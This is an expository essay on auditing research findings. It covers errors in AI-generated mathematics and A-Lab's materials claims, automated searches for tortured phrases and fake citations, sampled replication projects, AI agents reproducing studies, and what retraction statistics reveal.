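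An error in one result doesn't prove that everything built on it is false. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) describes AI systems that stored mathematical results along with the earlier results each one relied on. The systems rejected only three of 831 submissions when they reviewed their own work. A fresh verifier then rejected 20 of 206 records, but these were not selected at random, so the 10 percent rate is not an estimate for the whole store. The paper treats a rejected record as a reason to reassess the results that depend on it, since some may have another proof.

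The other 14 manuscripts that OpenAI corrected could contain further clusters. In its notes, the company describes what it changed but not why the model went wrong, so the 14 repairs could have 14 causes or only two or three.

*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* reports that a checking tool called OSVerify found a nontrivial mistake in each of a separate set of eleven OpenAI preprints. Experts confirmed the mistakes, though the main conclusions survived revision. The count does not show whether the mistakes had anything in common. The tool also found one error that affected three places in an AI-assisted proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a problem in number theory. Twelve earlier rounds of AI checking had missed the error.

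### The A-Lab's 36 successes

Shared faults are better documented in the work of A-Lab, the robotic laboratory at Berkeley that initially reported 41 new compounds. A-Lab mixes and heats ingredients, measures how the product scatters X-rays, and uses software to decide whether the target compound has formed. In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) reviewed all 43 products described in A-Lab's paper, including two that needed human help. A-Lab had classed 36 as successes and the other seven as partial successes.

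They found at least one of four faults in 35 of the 36 successes:

| Fault | Compounds affected, out of 36 |
|---|---|
| The proposed structure fitted the X-ray data very poorly | 18 |
| The structure used in the analysis differed from the predicted one | 8 |
| The prediction gave elements fixed positions, with no evidence that they were not mixed at random | 24 |
| The compound was already in the database of known crystals | 3 |

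The most common fault, which Cheetham and Seshadri also found in GNoME's list, came from how A-Lab chose its targets. A-Lab picked compounds that were in the Materials Project, a database of calculated crystals, but not in the standard record of crystals people had made. The Materials Project contains no compounds with randomly mixed elements, so a known mixed compound could appear there as a new, ordered one, and A-Lab would set out to make it.

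Five of the supposed discoveries were variants of one oxide of lead and antimony, and chemists had described mixed versions of all five in 1985 and 1986. For the variant containing tin, the predicted and known structures would produce almost identical X-ray patterns, so A-Lab's measurement could hardly have distinguished them.

A small random sample would have been enough to expose this fault. Five of the 36 successes, chosen at random, had a 97 percent chance of including at least two with unproven ordering. But the person checking them would have needed to know the chemistry of mixed crystals, since A-Lab's own software had accepted all 36.

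The A-Lab team accepted part of the criticism. In *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues explain that they had meant the compounds were new to the prediction platform, not necessarily to science. They removed one compound that had been in the training data by mistake, leaving 40 claimed successes. They then re-examined the X-ray patterns by hand, confirming the platform's conclusion in 36 cases and calling four inconclusive. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) dates the correction to 2026, two years after the critique.

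The two sides still disagree about the measurements. Leeman and colleagues judged half of the fits too poor to rely on, while the A-Lab team stands by nine-tenths of its identifications. The journal sent the new analysis to reviewers, which counts in its favour, and Leeman and colleagues had to reconstruct the data from published graphs. But the correction does not restore the claim that the shared fault undermined most, that the compounds were new to science.

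### Turning one error into a search

Once people understand a fault, they can often describe it precisely enough for software to look for it. Yamazaki, Huang and colleagues did this for mixed crystals in *Navigating Order-(Dis)Order Family Trees via Group-Subgroup Transitions*. When elements that share positions in a crystal separate so that each has its own fixed positions, the crystal loses some of its symmetry according to known rules. The software starts with an ordered structure, generates the more symmetrical structures it could have come from, and looks for them among recorded crystals.

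Yamazaki and colleagues first tested the search on 35 A-Lab compounds and found a known mixed version for 21 of them. In 16 cases, it matched the one Leeman and colleagues had identified by hand. In three more, the search found one they had suspected but not located. It missed at least one compound because the method does not cover that compound's kind of disorder.

They then applied the search to much larger collections. It flagged 6 percent of the 58,116 ordered crystals in the standard experimental record. Most of these are probably not mistakes, because some compounds exist in both ordered and mixed forms. So the 6 percent is a useful guide to how often the search flags a sound entry. The search flagged 23 percent of a widely used training set of 36,183 structures, far above the figure given earlier for GNoME.

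The fault also depends on how a model works. Yamazaki and colleagues examined 10,000 crystals from each of ten models trained on the same data. The share flagged ranged from 3.4 to 14.2 percent and was highest for two models that place atoms without enforcing crystal symmetry. Most of the flagged structures from models of that type had the lowest possible symmetry, which is rare in nature. A team could therefore group the crystals by model and symmetry, and look first at the low-symmetry ones from those models.

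The best-known search of this kind began in 2021, when the computer scientists Guillaume Cabanac, Cyril Labbé and Alexander Magazinov came across papers that said "counterfeit consciousness" instead of "artificial intelligence", or "colossal information" instead of "big data". They called these *tortured phrases*. The likely cause was software that people use to disguise copied text by replacing words with synonyms.

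Anyone could search for other papers containing these phrases. The researchers' first searches, with about 30 phrases, found more than 860 publications, 31 of them in one journal, *Microprocessors and Microsystems*. These papers contained other strange phrases, which the researchers added to the list and used to find more papers. The list eventually grew to thousands of phrases, and the number of flagged papers passed 10,000. This process is close to Thompson's method of searching around each discovery, except that the first examples did not come from a random sample, so the results can't be used to estimate how common such papers are.

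Some flags are false alarms. "Arbitrary woodland" is a garbled form of "random forest", a statistical method, but it could be a harmless description in a paper about trees. An author with limited English may also choose a strange synonym. A phrase that appears innocently in one paper in 100,000 would flag 1,000 papers in a collection of 100 million, so the researchers ask people to assess flagged papers. Several different tortured phrases in one paper are much stronger evidence than one, but even these show that someone disguised the wording, not that the result is false. For comparison, Ziemann and colleagues found only ten false alarms when they checked the spreadsheets their software had flagged, because a date in a column of gene names has few innocent explanations.

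Invented references may be the easiest machine error to search for, since software can check whether a cited paper exists. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* describes an audit of nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers by Maxim Topaz and colleagues, published as a letter in The Lancet. In the first seven weeks of 2026, about one paper in 277 cited a work that did not exist, compared with one in 2,828 in 2023. According to R&D World, the audit flagged 2,810 papers, and publishers had retracted or corrected only 1.6 percent of them, none because of the false references.

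Mathematical proofs need a stricter search because, as First Proof's referees found, a cited paper may exist but not contain the theorem attributed to it. *QED* (2026), which describes an AI system for writing proofs, reports that strong models got a high percentage of citations wrong in research-level proofs when no separate program checked them. The search has to compare each quoted theorem with its source, but it can still cover an entire collection without an expert studying every proof.

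### A catalogue of errors and their causes

To find out how far errors in AI output cluster, researchers need a published catalogue that gives the cause of each error. Existing records contain only part of this information. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) reports that FormalConjectures, a public collection of mathematical statements in Lean, had 3,604 statements and 511 accepted corrections of mistranslated ones by 2 October 2026. Anyone can compare the versions before and after each correction, but someone would still have to sort the corrections by cause.

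Errors that share a broad label may not form a useful cluster. *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (2026) divides failures into four types: invented citations, smuggled premises (claims the proof needs but never justifies), silent changes to the problem, and gaps between local and global arguments. It examines eight faulty proofs by one model and finds a smuggled premise in every one. The eight premises may have nothing else in common, in which case finding one would not help anyone find the next. A useful label would name a cause that people can search for, such as a particular lemma that the model misstates.

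How researchers collect the errors also matters. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes MathErrataBench, a test of how well models find problems in mathematics papers, and warns that deliberately inserted errors can be unnatural. Published corrections contain real errors, but only those that somebody noticed and admitted. To show how errors cluster in the whole output, the catalogue needs to take its errors from a random sample and record how many sound findings the readers also checked.

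A simple measure of clustering is the chance that two errors picked at random share a cause. In the example of 1,000 theorems, 30 of the 50 errors come from the misread lemma and the rest are unrelated, so 435 of the 1,225 pairs share a cause, or 36 percent. In OpenAI's October release, the 17 withdrawn or revised manuscripts form 136 pairs. If the 14 revisions were all unrelated, only the three pairs among the withdrawn papers would share a cause, or 2 percent. If the 14 had a single cause, the figure would be 69 percent. OpenAI could narrow that range by adding one line to its notes for each revised manuscript, saying what went wrong and where else it had looked for the same mistake.

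## What do sampled audits of the scientific literature reveal?

For more than a decade, scientists have been checking samples of human-produced research. They repeat some studies from a list of published findings, using new data, and count how many findings hold up. People often quote the resulting rates as if they described a whole field, so these projects are a good test of whether close study of a few findings supports reliable conclusions about the rest.

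Most of the projects count a replication as successful if it finds a *statistically significant* effect in the same direction as the original. A result is usually considered significant if one at least as extreme would occur less than 5 percent of the time if there were no real effect.

### Five projects

In *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (2015), the Open Science Collaboration began with the 488 articles that three leading psychology journals published in 2008. Coordinators released articles to volunteer teams in small batches, roughly in order of publication, so that nobody could pick freely from the whole list. Of the 158 articles released, teams claimed 111 and finished 100 replications in time. Teams usually repeated the last experiment in an article and tested one result from it. Of 97 positive results, 35 (36 percent) replicated. If all 97 effects had been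 real and as large as reported, about 89 should have replicated.

The Social Sciences Replication Project used a much shorter list and completed every replication on it. In *Evaluating the replicability of social science experiments in Nature and Science between 2010 and 2015*, Camerer, Dreber and colleagues (2018) repeated 21 experiments from those two journals, with samples about five times as large as the originals on average. Thirteen of the 21 results (62 percent) replicated.

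The Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology chose papers for their influence. According to Errington, Denis and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology*, the team looked for the most cited and most read laboratory papers from 2010 to 2012 and settled on 53, all but three of them from the Nature, Cell and Science families of journals. The team planned to repeat 193 experiments and completed 50, from 23 papers. One experiment can measure several effects. Errington, Mathur and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology*, report that of the 97 positive effects for which the original papers gave numbers and not just a representative image, 42 (43 percent) replicated.

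The Brazilian Reproducibility Initiative set out to repeat 60 to 100 experiments from Brazilian life science articles, each in several laboratories. It concentrated on three common methods that many laboratories could perform. *Estimating the replicability of Brazilian biomedical science* (2025) reports valid replications of 47 experiments, with success rates between 15 and 45 percent, depending on the criterion.

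The largest of these projects is part of SCORE, a programme funded by DARPA, the US defence research agency. Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, started from a random sample of 3,900 papers published between 2009 and 2018 in 62 journals. They made 1,500 of these eligible for replication, began work on 198 and completed 164. When they tested several claims from one paper, they counted the fraction that replicated, so one success in three claims counted as a third. By this count, 80.8 of the 164 papers replicated, or 49 percent (95 percent confidence interval 44 to 55).

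| Project | Planned or eligible | Completed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology, 2015 | 158 articles | 100 replications | 36% of results |
| Nature and Science, 2018 | 21 experiments | 21 experiments | 62% of experiments |
| Cancer biology, 2021 | 193 experiments | 50 experiments | 43% of effects |
| Brazilian biomedicine, 2025 | 60 to 100 experiments | 47 experiments | 15–45%, by criterion |
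| SCORE, 2026 | 1,500 papers | 164 papers | 49% of papers |

The projects chose their findings in different ways and counted different units, so ranking the fields by the last column would be a mistake.

### Where random selection broke down

SCORE came closest to a random sample of a broad literature, but only at the start. Researchers then had to match papers with teams that had the skill, equipment and time to replicate them, and at that point, Tyner and colleagues write, "random sampling is lost". Psychology made up 24 percent of the original 3,900 papers but 35 percent of the completed replications, while education fell from 11 to 8 percent and political science from 14 to 9 percent.

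Weighting each discipline's success rate by its share of the 3,900 papers corrects this imbalance between disciplines and raises the overall rate from 49 percent to about 50 percent. The change is small because the disciplines had fairly similar rates, from 43 percent in economics to 63 percent in education. The differences were not statistically significant.

Weighting can't correct for selection within a discipline. If teams repeated a cheap questionnaire study but not an expensive ten-year survey, the repeated study provides little evidence about whether the survey would replicate. Tyner and colleagues point out that one can invent plausible reasons for expensive research to be more replicable, less replicable or neither.

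The psychology project had the same difficulty. Teams left 47 of the 158 available articles unclaimed, often because the studies needed macaques, people with autism, eye-tracking machines or brain scanners. Eklund and colleagues found the software fault that may have affected thousands of papers in brain-scanning research. A sample of studies that volunteers have the means to repeat may therefore largely miss a known class of errors, and a larger sample chosen in the same way would not help much.

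Even a perfectly random sample describes only the list it was drawn from. The psychology project covered one year of three journals, and the 21 experiments came from Nature and Science, two of the most selective journals in the world. The cancer biology project picked its papers by impact. This was a sensible way to protect later research, since errors in influential papers are likely to do the most harm, but it leaves the replication rate among ordinary cancer papers unknown.

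SCORE also considered only positive claims, so it can't show how often researchers dismiss real effects. Kane and Kimmelman (2021), in *Is preclinical research in cancer biology reproducible enough?*, raise a similar concern about laboratory research on cancer. They compare this research to a diagnostic machine used to choose which treatments to test in patients. Checking the treatments it selects reveals false positives, but finding the effective treatments it missed would require checking the rejected ones too.

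### The 143 missing experiments

The cancer biology team lost experiments at every stage. The original papers described none of the 193 experiments fully enough for the team to repeat it without asking the authors for details. For 32 percent of the experiments, the authors did not reply or were no help, and for 68 percent the team could not obtain the original data even in summary. In one case the authors agreed to share a piece of engineered DNA, but the replicating laboratory still did not have it after more than a year of legal paperwork and had to make its own.

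Journal reviewers approved plans for 87 experiments, and the laboratories started 76. Of those, 51 needed changes to the approved plan. One experiment, on whether some brain tumours grow their own blood vessels, required at least 80 percent of the cancer cells to carry an added gene. The laboratory tried new cells, new DNA and the original authors' suggestions but never reached 80 percent, so it gave up without testing the claim.

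*Experiments from unfinished Registered Reports in the Reproducibility Project* describes what happened to 11 papers whose approved plans the team did not fully carry out. Work on four stopped without any result, two produced incomplete results, and the other five had some finished experiments. The team also dropped some workable experiments at an early stage to pay for others that were further along. A completed experiment cost about $53,000, and the whole process took 197 weeks on average, or nearly four years.

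To see how much the missing experiments matter, suppose that 26 of the 50 completed experiments succeeded. This matches the 52 percent success rate (17 of 33) for experiments whose original papers gave numerical positive results. If the other 143 would all have failed, the rate for the planned 193 is

26/193 ≈ 13 percent,

and if they would all have succeeded, it is

(26 + 143)/193 ≈ 88 percent.

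Neither extreme is likely, but even a moderate difference would matter. If 30 percent of the missing experiments would have succeeded, the overall rate would be about 36 percent.

Nobody knows whether the missing experiments would have replicated more or less often than the completed ones. Authors who doubt their own results may be slow to help, and an experiment that the team can't get to work may never have worked as described. But some experiments may be missing only because they are difficult, and the team stopped others for reasons unrelated to their results.

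SCORE completed an even smaller share of its eligible papers, 164 of 1,500. This would have been harmless if chance alone had decided which ones, but it biases the results when a study's difficulty or its authors' willingness to help determines whether anyone checks it. Drop-out after the start was modest, with 34 of the 198 papers that teams began left unfinished. Depending on how many of those 34 are counted as successes, the success rate for the 198 is between 41 and 58 percent.

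### How the definition of success moves the rate

Tyner and colleagues applied 13 definitions of success to the SCORE replications, and the success rate ranged from 29 to 75 percent depending on the definition. That range is about four times as wide as the confidence interval from sampling error.

The most generous definition counts a replication as successful if the effect is significant when the original and new data are pooled. Every original study in the sample had found a positive result, so a strong original can outweigh a replication that finds no effect. The strictest definition requires the original effect to lie within the replication's 95 percent confidence interval, so a real effect fails if the original study overstated it. Even a replication that finds a stronger effect than the original can fail.

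The cancer biology results vary just as much. Among positive effects with numerical results, 79 percent of replications pointed in the same direction as the original, though 50 percent would be expected by chance. Only 18 percent of the original effects fell within the replication's confidence interval. When success meant meeting at least three of five criteria, 40 percent of positive effects replicated, as did 80 percent of null effects, where the original study had reported no effect.

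A team that audits machine output can't avoid this problem by sampling more findings. It has to decide what counts as an error before it sees the results. Ideally, it also reports the error rate under both a lenient and a strict definition, as First Proof's grades of minor and major revision would allow.

### An error that most of the studies shared

Effects shrank in all of these projects, which is stronger evidence than any single success rate. In the psychology project, the average effect fell from a correlation of 0.40 to 0.20, and the original effect was stronger in 82 of 99 pairs. In the cancer biology project, the median effect was 85 percent smaller in the replications, and 92 percent of replicated effects were smaller than the originals. In SCORE, the median correlation fell from 0.25 to 0.10.

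Selective publication could produce much of this shrinkage. Suppose the true correlation is 0.10 and many teams measure it with about 100 participants each, so their estimates typically miss by about 0.10. Only estimates above roughly 0.20 are significant. About 17 percent of the teams get a significant estimate, and those estimates average 0.25. If journals publish only significant results, readers see an effect two and a half times its true size, even though every team worked honestly.

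These figures happen to match SCORE's medians, but its original studies typically had about 200 participants. At that size, the same calculation gives a published average of about 0.18, so the filter may not be the whole explanation. Selective analysis, in which researchers try several methods and report the one that works, would also widen the gap between published and replicated results, as would differences between the original studies and the replications. The Open Science Collaboration calls publication, selection and reporting biases plausible explanations but does not claim to have measured them.

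Here, closely studying a small sample does seem to reveal a systematic error in the papers that weren't sampled. A reader of an unsampled psychology paper from 2008 has good reason to think that its effect is overstated, because the same filter probably acted on it. The reader still can't tell whether the effect exists, because replication rates apply to groups of papers. Those rates were about a quarter for social psychology and half for cognitive psychology. The project also tried to replicate each effect only once, which the Open Science Collaboration describes as broad and shallow evidence.

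Machine output can pass through a similar filter. A company that runs a model on thousands of data questions and releases only the striking answers would overstate effects, even if every analysis were correct.

### Does a failed replication show that the original was wrong?

Critics of the psychology project thought many of its replications failed because they didn't follow the original studies closely enough. Gilbert, King and colleagues argued in *Comment on "Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science"* (2016) that some replications differed greatly from the originals in their participants and settings. They also pointed out that about 60 percent of replications succeeded when the original authors had endorsed the plan beforehand, but only 15 percent did otherwise.

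This is less damaging than it looks, because authors chose whether to endorse the plans, and those who privately doubted their results may have been less willing to. *Many Labs 5* (Ebersole and colleagues, 2020) tested the objection. Researchers took ten of the psychology project's studies whose plans the original authors had not endorsed, improved the plans with expert review, and ran both versions in many laboratories. The median correlation was 0.05 with the improved plans and 0.04 with the old ones, compared with 0.37 in the original studies. Poor copying therefore does not explain these ten failures, though it may explain others.

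It can still be hard to say what counts as a faithful replication. Tyner and colleagues cite a 2009 American study that used President Obama as a stimulus. Someone repeating it today could use Obama, the current president or the leader of the participants' own country, and the right choice depends on which feature of Obama mattered. People also judge a replication differently once they know the result. When the cancer biology team planned to test a drug on cells from Ewing's sarcoma, a bone cancer, reviewers accepted cell lines that did not all match the original ones. After the replication failed to find a significant effect, reviewers cited the different cells as a likely reason and wanted the result called inconclusive. The team refused because nobody had tested that explanation.

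A replication can also fail by chance. Suppose half of a set of claims are true, and a replication detects a true effect 92 percent of the time, the average planned for in the psychology project. A claim that fails replication then still has about an 8 percent chance of being true. But the 92 percent assumes that the effect is as large as the original study reported. If true effects are smaller, and replications detect only half of them, the chance rises to about 34 percent. One failure should then lower confidence in a claim, but it is a poor reason to discard it.

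A successful replication is also ambiguous, because it can use the same faulty measure as the original study and reach the same wrong result. In mathematics, a failed check in a sample of proofs is usually clearer evidence than a failed replication, because a referee who produces a counterexample to a lemma has shown that the lemma is false.

### Could anyone have predicted the failures?

Researchers have tested forecasts of replication results with *prediction markets*. Before the results are known, participants trade contracts that pay out if a study replicates, and the price serves as the group's estimate of the probability that it will. In *Using prediction markets to estimate the reproducibility of scientific research*, Dreber, Pfeiffer and colleagues (2015) ran markets on 41 completed studies from the psychology project. The market forecasts were correct for 71 percent of the studies,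 compared with 58 percent for a survey of the same people. Since 25 of the 41 studies failed to replicate, predicting failure every time would have been correct for 61 percent.

*Predicting replicability* (Gordon and colleagues, 2021) pooled 103 findings from four projects. About half of the findings had replicated, and prediction markets correctly predicted whether a finding would replicate 73 percent of the time. The markets did particularly well on the 21 experiments from Nature and Science, where the average price implied a success rate of 63 percent and Camerer and colleagues found a rate of 62 percent.

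Simple statistics predict replication nearly as well. In *Predicting the replicability of social science lab experiments* (2019), Altmejd, Dreber and colleagues trained a model on features such as sample size and effect size, and it was right about 70 percent of the time. Some of the same features were also linked to replication in the psychology project. Of original results with very strong evidence (a p-value below 0.001), 63 percent replicated, compared with two of the 11 that had only just reached significance. Simple effects replicated 47 percent of the time, compared with 22 percent for *interactions*, in which one factor changes the effect of another.

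DARPA's programme aimed to produce automatic confidence scores that would "guide attention and resource allocation", according to *Systematizing Confidence in Open Research and Evidence (SCORE)* (2026). PAA's *Collection of Papers Reporting SCORE Outcomes* (2026) describes the programme's human experts as reasonably accurate at forecasting replication. Tyner and colleagues mention only modest correlations between replication outcomes and other indicators of credibility in a first analysis.

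In the psychology project, more surprising results were less likely to replicate, but the relationship was weak, with a rank correlation of −0.24. Squaring this suggests that surprise is associated with roughly 6 percent of the variation in outcomes. The strength of the original evidence was a somewhat better predictor, with a correlation of −0.33 between the p-value and replication. Ratings of a result's importance and its authors' expertise barely predicted replication. Flagging surprising results can help people decide what to read first, but these correlations do not justify trusting the results that are not flagged.

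A risk score that works well where half of the findings are wrong can flag mostly sound findings where errors are rare. Suppose a score correctly classifies 73 percent of wrong findings and 73 percent of sound ones. If half of the findings in a collection are wrong, 73 percent of those it flags are wrong. But if only 5 percent of 10,000 findings are wrong, it flags 365 wrong findings and 2,565 sound ones, so only 12 percent of the flagged findings are wrong. That is still two and a half times the rate in a random sample, but readers have 2,930 findings to check, and the score misses 135 errors.

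Scores also depend on which replications the model was trained on. A model trained on studies that volunteers had the resources to repeat has learned little about research using macaques or brain scans, and nothing about proofs. Theorems don't have p-values or sample sizes, so a team would have to build a risk score for machine-written mathematics from errors in machine-written mathematics.

### Letting AI agents repeat the work

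An AI agent that could repeat studies would remove much of the cost of these audits, at least for research done on a computer. Most tests of such agents so far concern *computational reproduction*, which means running the same analysis on the same data to check whether it gives the published numbers. This is easier than replication with new data and proves less. For example, rerunning an old brain-scan analysis with the same faulty software would have reproduced its false positives.

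In *CORE-Bench* (2024), Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues gave agents the code and data from 90 papers in computer science, social science and medicine. The best agent solved 21 percent of the hardest tasks. In December 2025 Kapoor declared the benchmark solved, after Claude Opus 4.5 scored 78 percent under automatic grading and 95 percent once people corrected the grader's mistakes. Automatic grading can therefore substantially understate an agent's ability. Siegel and colleagues chose papers whose results they could reproduce, so the scores can't be used to estimate how often published papers fail.

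Reproducing experiments is harder without the authors' code. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) asked agents to rebuild the experiments in 20 machine-learning papers from scratch. The best agent earned 21 percent of the available marks. One attempt with OpenAI's o1 model cost about $400, and automatic grading added about $66. Newer models would probably score much higher.

Reproducing a result is also a chance to look for mistakes, and AI agents did poorly at this in one experiment. *Comparing Human-Only, AI-Assisted, and AI-Led Teams on Assessing Research Reproducibility in Quantitative Social Science* (Brodeur and colleagues, 2025) randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams. The share of results reproduced was 57 percentage points lower for AI-led teams than for teams working without AI, and the AI-led teams found about one fewer major error each. AI-assisted teams reproduced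 as many results as human-only teams but also found fewer major errors. The AI systems were early ones, so the gap in reproduction has probably narrowed. The missed errors are more worrying for an audit, because a result can be reproducible and still rest on a mistake.

Agents might eventually do some real replications as well. Teams in SCORE tried to replicate 164 papers. For 66 of them, the teams used existing data that the original authors had not used, and 51 percent of these replications succeeded. The rate was 48 percent for the other 98, for which the teams collected new data. Much of the work in the 66 replications with existing data is finding and analysing a suitable dataset, which needs no laboratory. Using agents could also cost far less. At the cancer biology project's price, 300 experiments would cost about $16 million, while 300 attempts at PaperBench's 2025 price, with grading,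 would cost about $140,000.

### A comparable audit of machine findings

Someone planning an audit of AI-generated findings could avoid several of these problems. The producer can save the code, data and instructions behind every finding, so auditors don't have to request them from authors who have changed jobs. This would take deliberate effort, like the record-keeping that Wang and colleagues built into one of the systems in their claim audit. The producer can also list every attempt, including the failures, which journals never did for the psychologists.

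As in the replication projects, some of the selected findings will be hard to finish studying because they need a rare specialist or an expensive experiment. For a similar problem, unreturned postal surveys, Hansen and Hurwitz proposed in 1946 drawing a random sample of the missing cases and spending whatever it takes to complete those.

Suppose a team draws 300 findings and its referees finish 240, of which 12 are wrong, or 5 percent. From the 60 unfinished findings it draws 20 at random, pays for the specialists they need, and finds four errors. Each of these 20 stands for three unfinished findings, so the estimate for the whole sample is

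12 + 4 × 3 = 24 wrong findings out of 300,

or 8 percent. The 240 easier findings alone would have given an estimate that was too low. The cancer biology team could have applied this method to its 143 missing experiments, although some would have remained impossible at any price.

An audit of machine output should also try to explain each failure. The replication projects could rarely do so, because a failed replication doesn't show which step of the original went wrong. With a machine, auditors can find the faulty step in the saved record and rerun the same model on the same task. If the model makes the same mistake in eight of ten new attempts, the error is probably systematic, and auditors can look for it in the findings nobody has read.

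## Which errors surface when nobody assigns the checking?

Rivals, users and curious readers find some errors without being asked. If they did so reliably, a team could leave the checking of famous results to them. Scientific journals have a long record of the errors such readers catch.

### How many papers journals retract

A *retraction* is a notice that people should no longer rely on a paper. Retractions are rare but have become much more common. *The Retraction Epidemic in Science Across Publishers, Fields, and Countries* (Venturini, Urbinati and colleagues, 2026) found that publishers had retracted about 31,000 of the 107 million articles and conference papers that appeared from 1992 to 2021. The retracted share doubled about every 5.6 years over that period, reaching 0.12 percent for papers from 2021. *Prevalence and Trends in Global Retractions Explored Through a Topic Lens* (2025)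 puts the annual rate above 0.2 percent in 2022 and attributes the rise partly to mass retractions. The number of notices may have fallen since then. RetractBASE's *2025 Annual report* counts 6,844 in 2025, 18.5 percent fewer than in 2024, but notes that the databases may not yet include all of that year's retractions.

*How Ten Publishers Retract Research* (Oppenlaender, 2026) examines 46,087 retractions from the Retraction Watch database. A retraction can have several reasons. Problems with results or conclusions were among the reasons in 39 percent of cases, third-party involvement in 36 percent, plagiarism in 31 percent, concerns about data in 26 percent and concerns about peer review in 23 percent. Many of these papers were therefore dishonest, so a count of retractions is a poor guide to how often honest researchers make mistakes.

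Retraction usually takes a couple of years. Venturini and colleagues report a median of about two years for papers from the last decade of their data. The time varies widely by publisher, and Oppenlaender's medians range from 41 days at the engineering publisher IEEE to 1,568 days (more than four years) at PLoS. In rheumatology, 31 percent of retractions took more than three years, according to *Retractions in Rheumatology*.

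Retraction rates vary even more widely. Elsevier has retracted about 4 of every 10,000 papers and Hindawi 320. Hindawi's figure comes largely from mass retractions around the time Wiley bought the company. The computing society ACM issued 347 of its 354 retractions in one quarter of 2021, when it withdrew papers from two conference proceedings. These figures depend heavily on when a publisher decides to investigate. Readers can also learn little from them about causes in some fields, since IEEE gave little or no explanation for 9,526 of its retractions.

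### More errors or more readers?

*Retracted Science and the Retraction Index* (Fang and Casadevall, 2011) is the best-known evidence that prominent work gets more scrutiny. Fang and Casadevall divided the number of retractions at each of 17 journals from 2001 to 2010 by the number of articles the journal had published, then compared the result with the journal's impact factor, the average number of citations its recent articles receive. Journals with higher impact factors retracted a larger share of their papers, and the correlation was strong. In a comment under Retraction Watch's *Is it time for a Retraction Index?* (2011), Fang said he thought closer scrutiny and stronger incentives to cheat both contributed. Retraction Watch's *Why Growing Retractions Are (Mostly) a Good Sign* (2013) gives a third explanation, that prestigious journals may be better at acting on complaints because they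 are more likely to have clear policies on misconduct.

Retraction counts can't separate these explanations. A journal's retraction rate is the share of its papers with a serious fault multiplied by the chance that somebody finds the fault and the journal acts. Suppose a famous journal retracts 10 of every 10,000 papers and an obscure one retracts 1. It might be that 2 percent of papers are faulty in both, and the famous journal retracts 5 percent of its faulty papers while the obscure one retracts 0.5 percent. The obscure journal would then have 199 unretracted faulty papers in every 10,000. Or both might retract 5 percent of their faulty papers, with 2 percent of papers faulty in the famous journal and 0.2 percent in the obscure one, which would then have only 19 unretracted faulty papers in every 10,000.

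Experts could tell which story is true by studying 500 randomly chosen papers from each journal. They would expect to find about ten faulty papers in each journal if the first story is true, but about ten in one journal and only one in the other if the second is true.

In *How many scientific papers should be retracted?*, Cokol, Iossifov and colleagues (2007) tried to separate the two factors with a model in which a journal's impact could affect both the chance that a flawed article gets past its reviewers and the chance that readers catch it later. According to Nature's summary, quoted in Overcoming Bias' *In Obscurity Errors Remain*, high- and low-impact journals differ little in how well they detect flawed articles before publication, and Cokol attributes the extra retractions at high-impact journals to extra scrutiny. The data were 596 retracted articles, and Cokol and colleagues estimated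 that between 10,000 and 100,000 articles deserved retraction. On their figures, between 0.6 and 6 percent of the articles that deserved retraction had been retracted. The width of that range shows how little can be inferred from the counts without further assumptions.

In a 2012 study, Jeffrey Furman, Kyle Jensen and Fiona Murray compared biomedical articles that journals retracted between 1972 and 2006 with similar unretracted articles. Highly cited articles were more likely to be retracted, but author prominence made no systematic difference. The researchers took this as evidence that attention drives retraction, but acknowledged that they could not measure how much false science was still in circulation.

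Others think scrutiny matters less. In *Why Has the Number of Scientific Retractions Increased?*, Steen, Casadevall and Fang (2013) reasoned that if closer reading exposes bad papers, widely read journals should retract them sooner. They found no such pattern overall among 2,047 retractions. High-impact journals were slightly faster to retract for misconduct, but impact explained only about 1 percent of the variation in delay. However, this test includes only papers that somebody caught. If most frauds in obscure journals go undetected, they are missing from the data instead of counting as slow retractions, so the test understates the effect of scrutiny.

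Brembs (2018) argues in *Prestigious Science Journals Struggle to Reach Even Average Reliability* that if more readers led to more retractions, they should also lead to more citations, and that the link with citations should be stronger because citing a paper is much easier than getting it retracted. But journal rank explains about 20 percent of the variation in citations and almost 80 percent of the variation in retractions. The comparison is probably uneven, because the first figure seems to describe individual papers and the second whole journals, and journal averages nearly always fit a line better than individual papers do.

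Brembs is more persuasive when he sets retractions aside and compares the quality of papers that remain in print. Higher-ranking journals had more spreadsheet errors in gene names, worse models of molecular structure, and, in psychology, studies with less statistical power. But duplicated images, the fault in his list that most resembles grounds for retraction, were less common in higher-ranking journals. If those journals publish fewer bad images and still retract more papers, attention or willingness to act probably explains some of the difference in retractions, although evidence from duplicated images can't settle the question for other kinds of fault.

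### Old frauds and known offenders

Steen and colleagues also show how frauds get discovered years later. Of 241 fraudulent papers that journals retracted at least five years after publication, only 25 were by authors with a single retraction. The anaesthetist Joachim Boldt and his associates accounted for 69 retractions in 2011, and 46 of those papers were at least five years old. Presumably someone caught Boldt on one paper, and investigators then checked his others.

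So discovering one fraud can expose a serial fraudster's early papers that were missed at first, much as one misused lemma can lead readers to others, but an isolated fraud can't be exposed this way. The small number of late retractions among one-time offenders could mean that isolated frauds are rare, or that hardly anyone finds them after the first few years.

Even a large audience does not guarantee that falsified papers will be retracted quickly. A 2008 study of 14 leading journals states its conclusion in its title, *Falsified papers in high-impact journals were slow to retract and indistinguishable from nonfraudulent papers*.

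### Searching whole sets of papers

Searching every paper in a set for one kind of fault, whether or not anyone has complained, gives a better estimate of what readers miss. For *The Prevalence of Inappropriate Image Duplication in Biomedical Research Publications* (2016), Bik, Casadevall and Fang inspected 20,621 papers from 40 journals by eye for photographs reused as evidence of different experiments. They found such duplications in 782 papers, or 3.8 percent, and at least half of the problem figures showed signs of deliberate manipulation. Bik reported the papers to the journals, but by her account most had been neither corrected nor retracted five years later.

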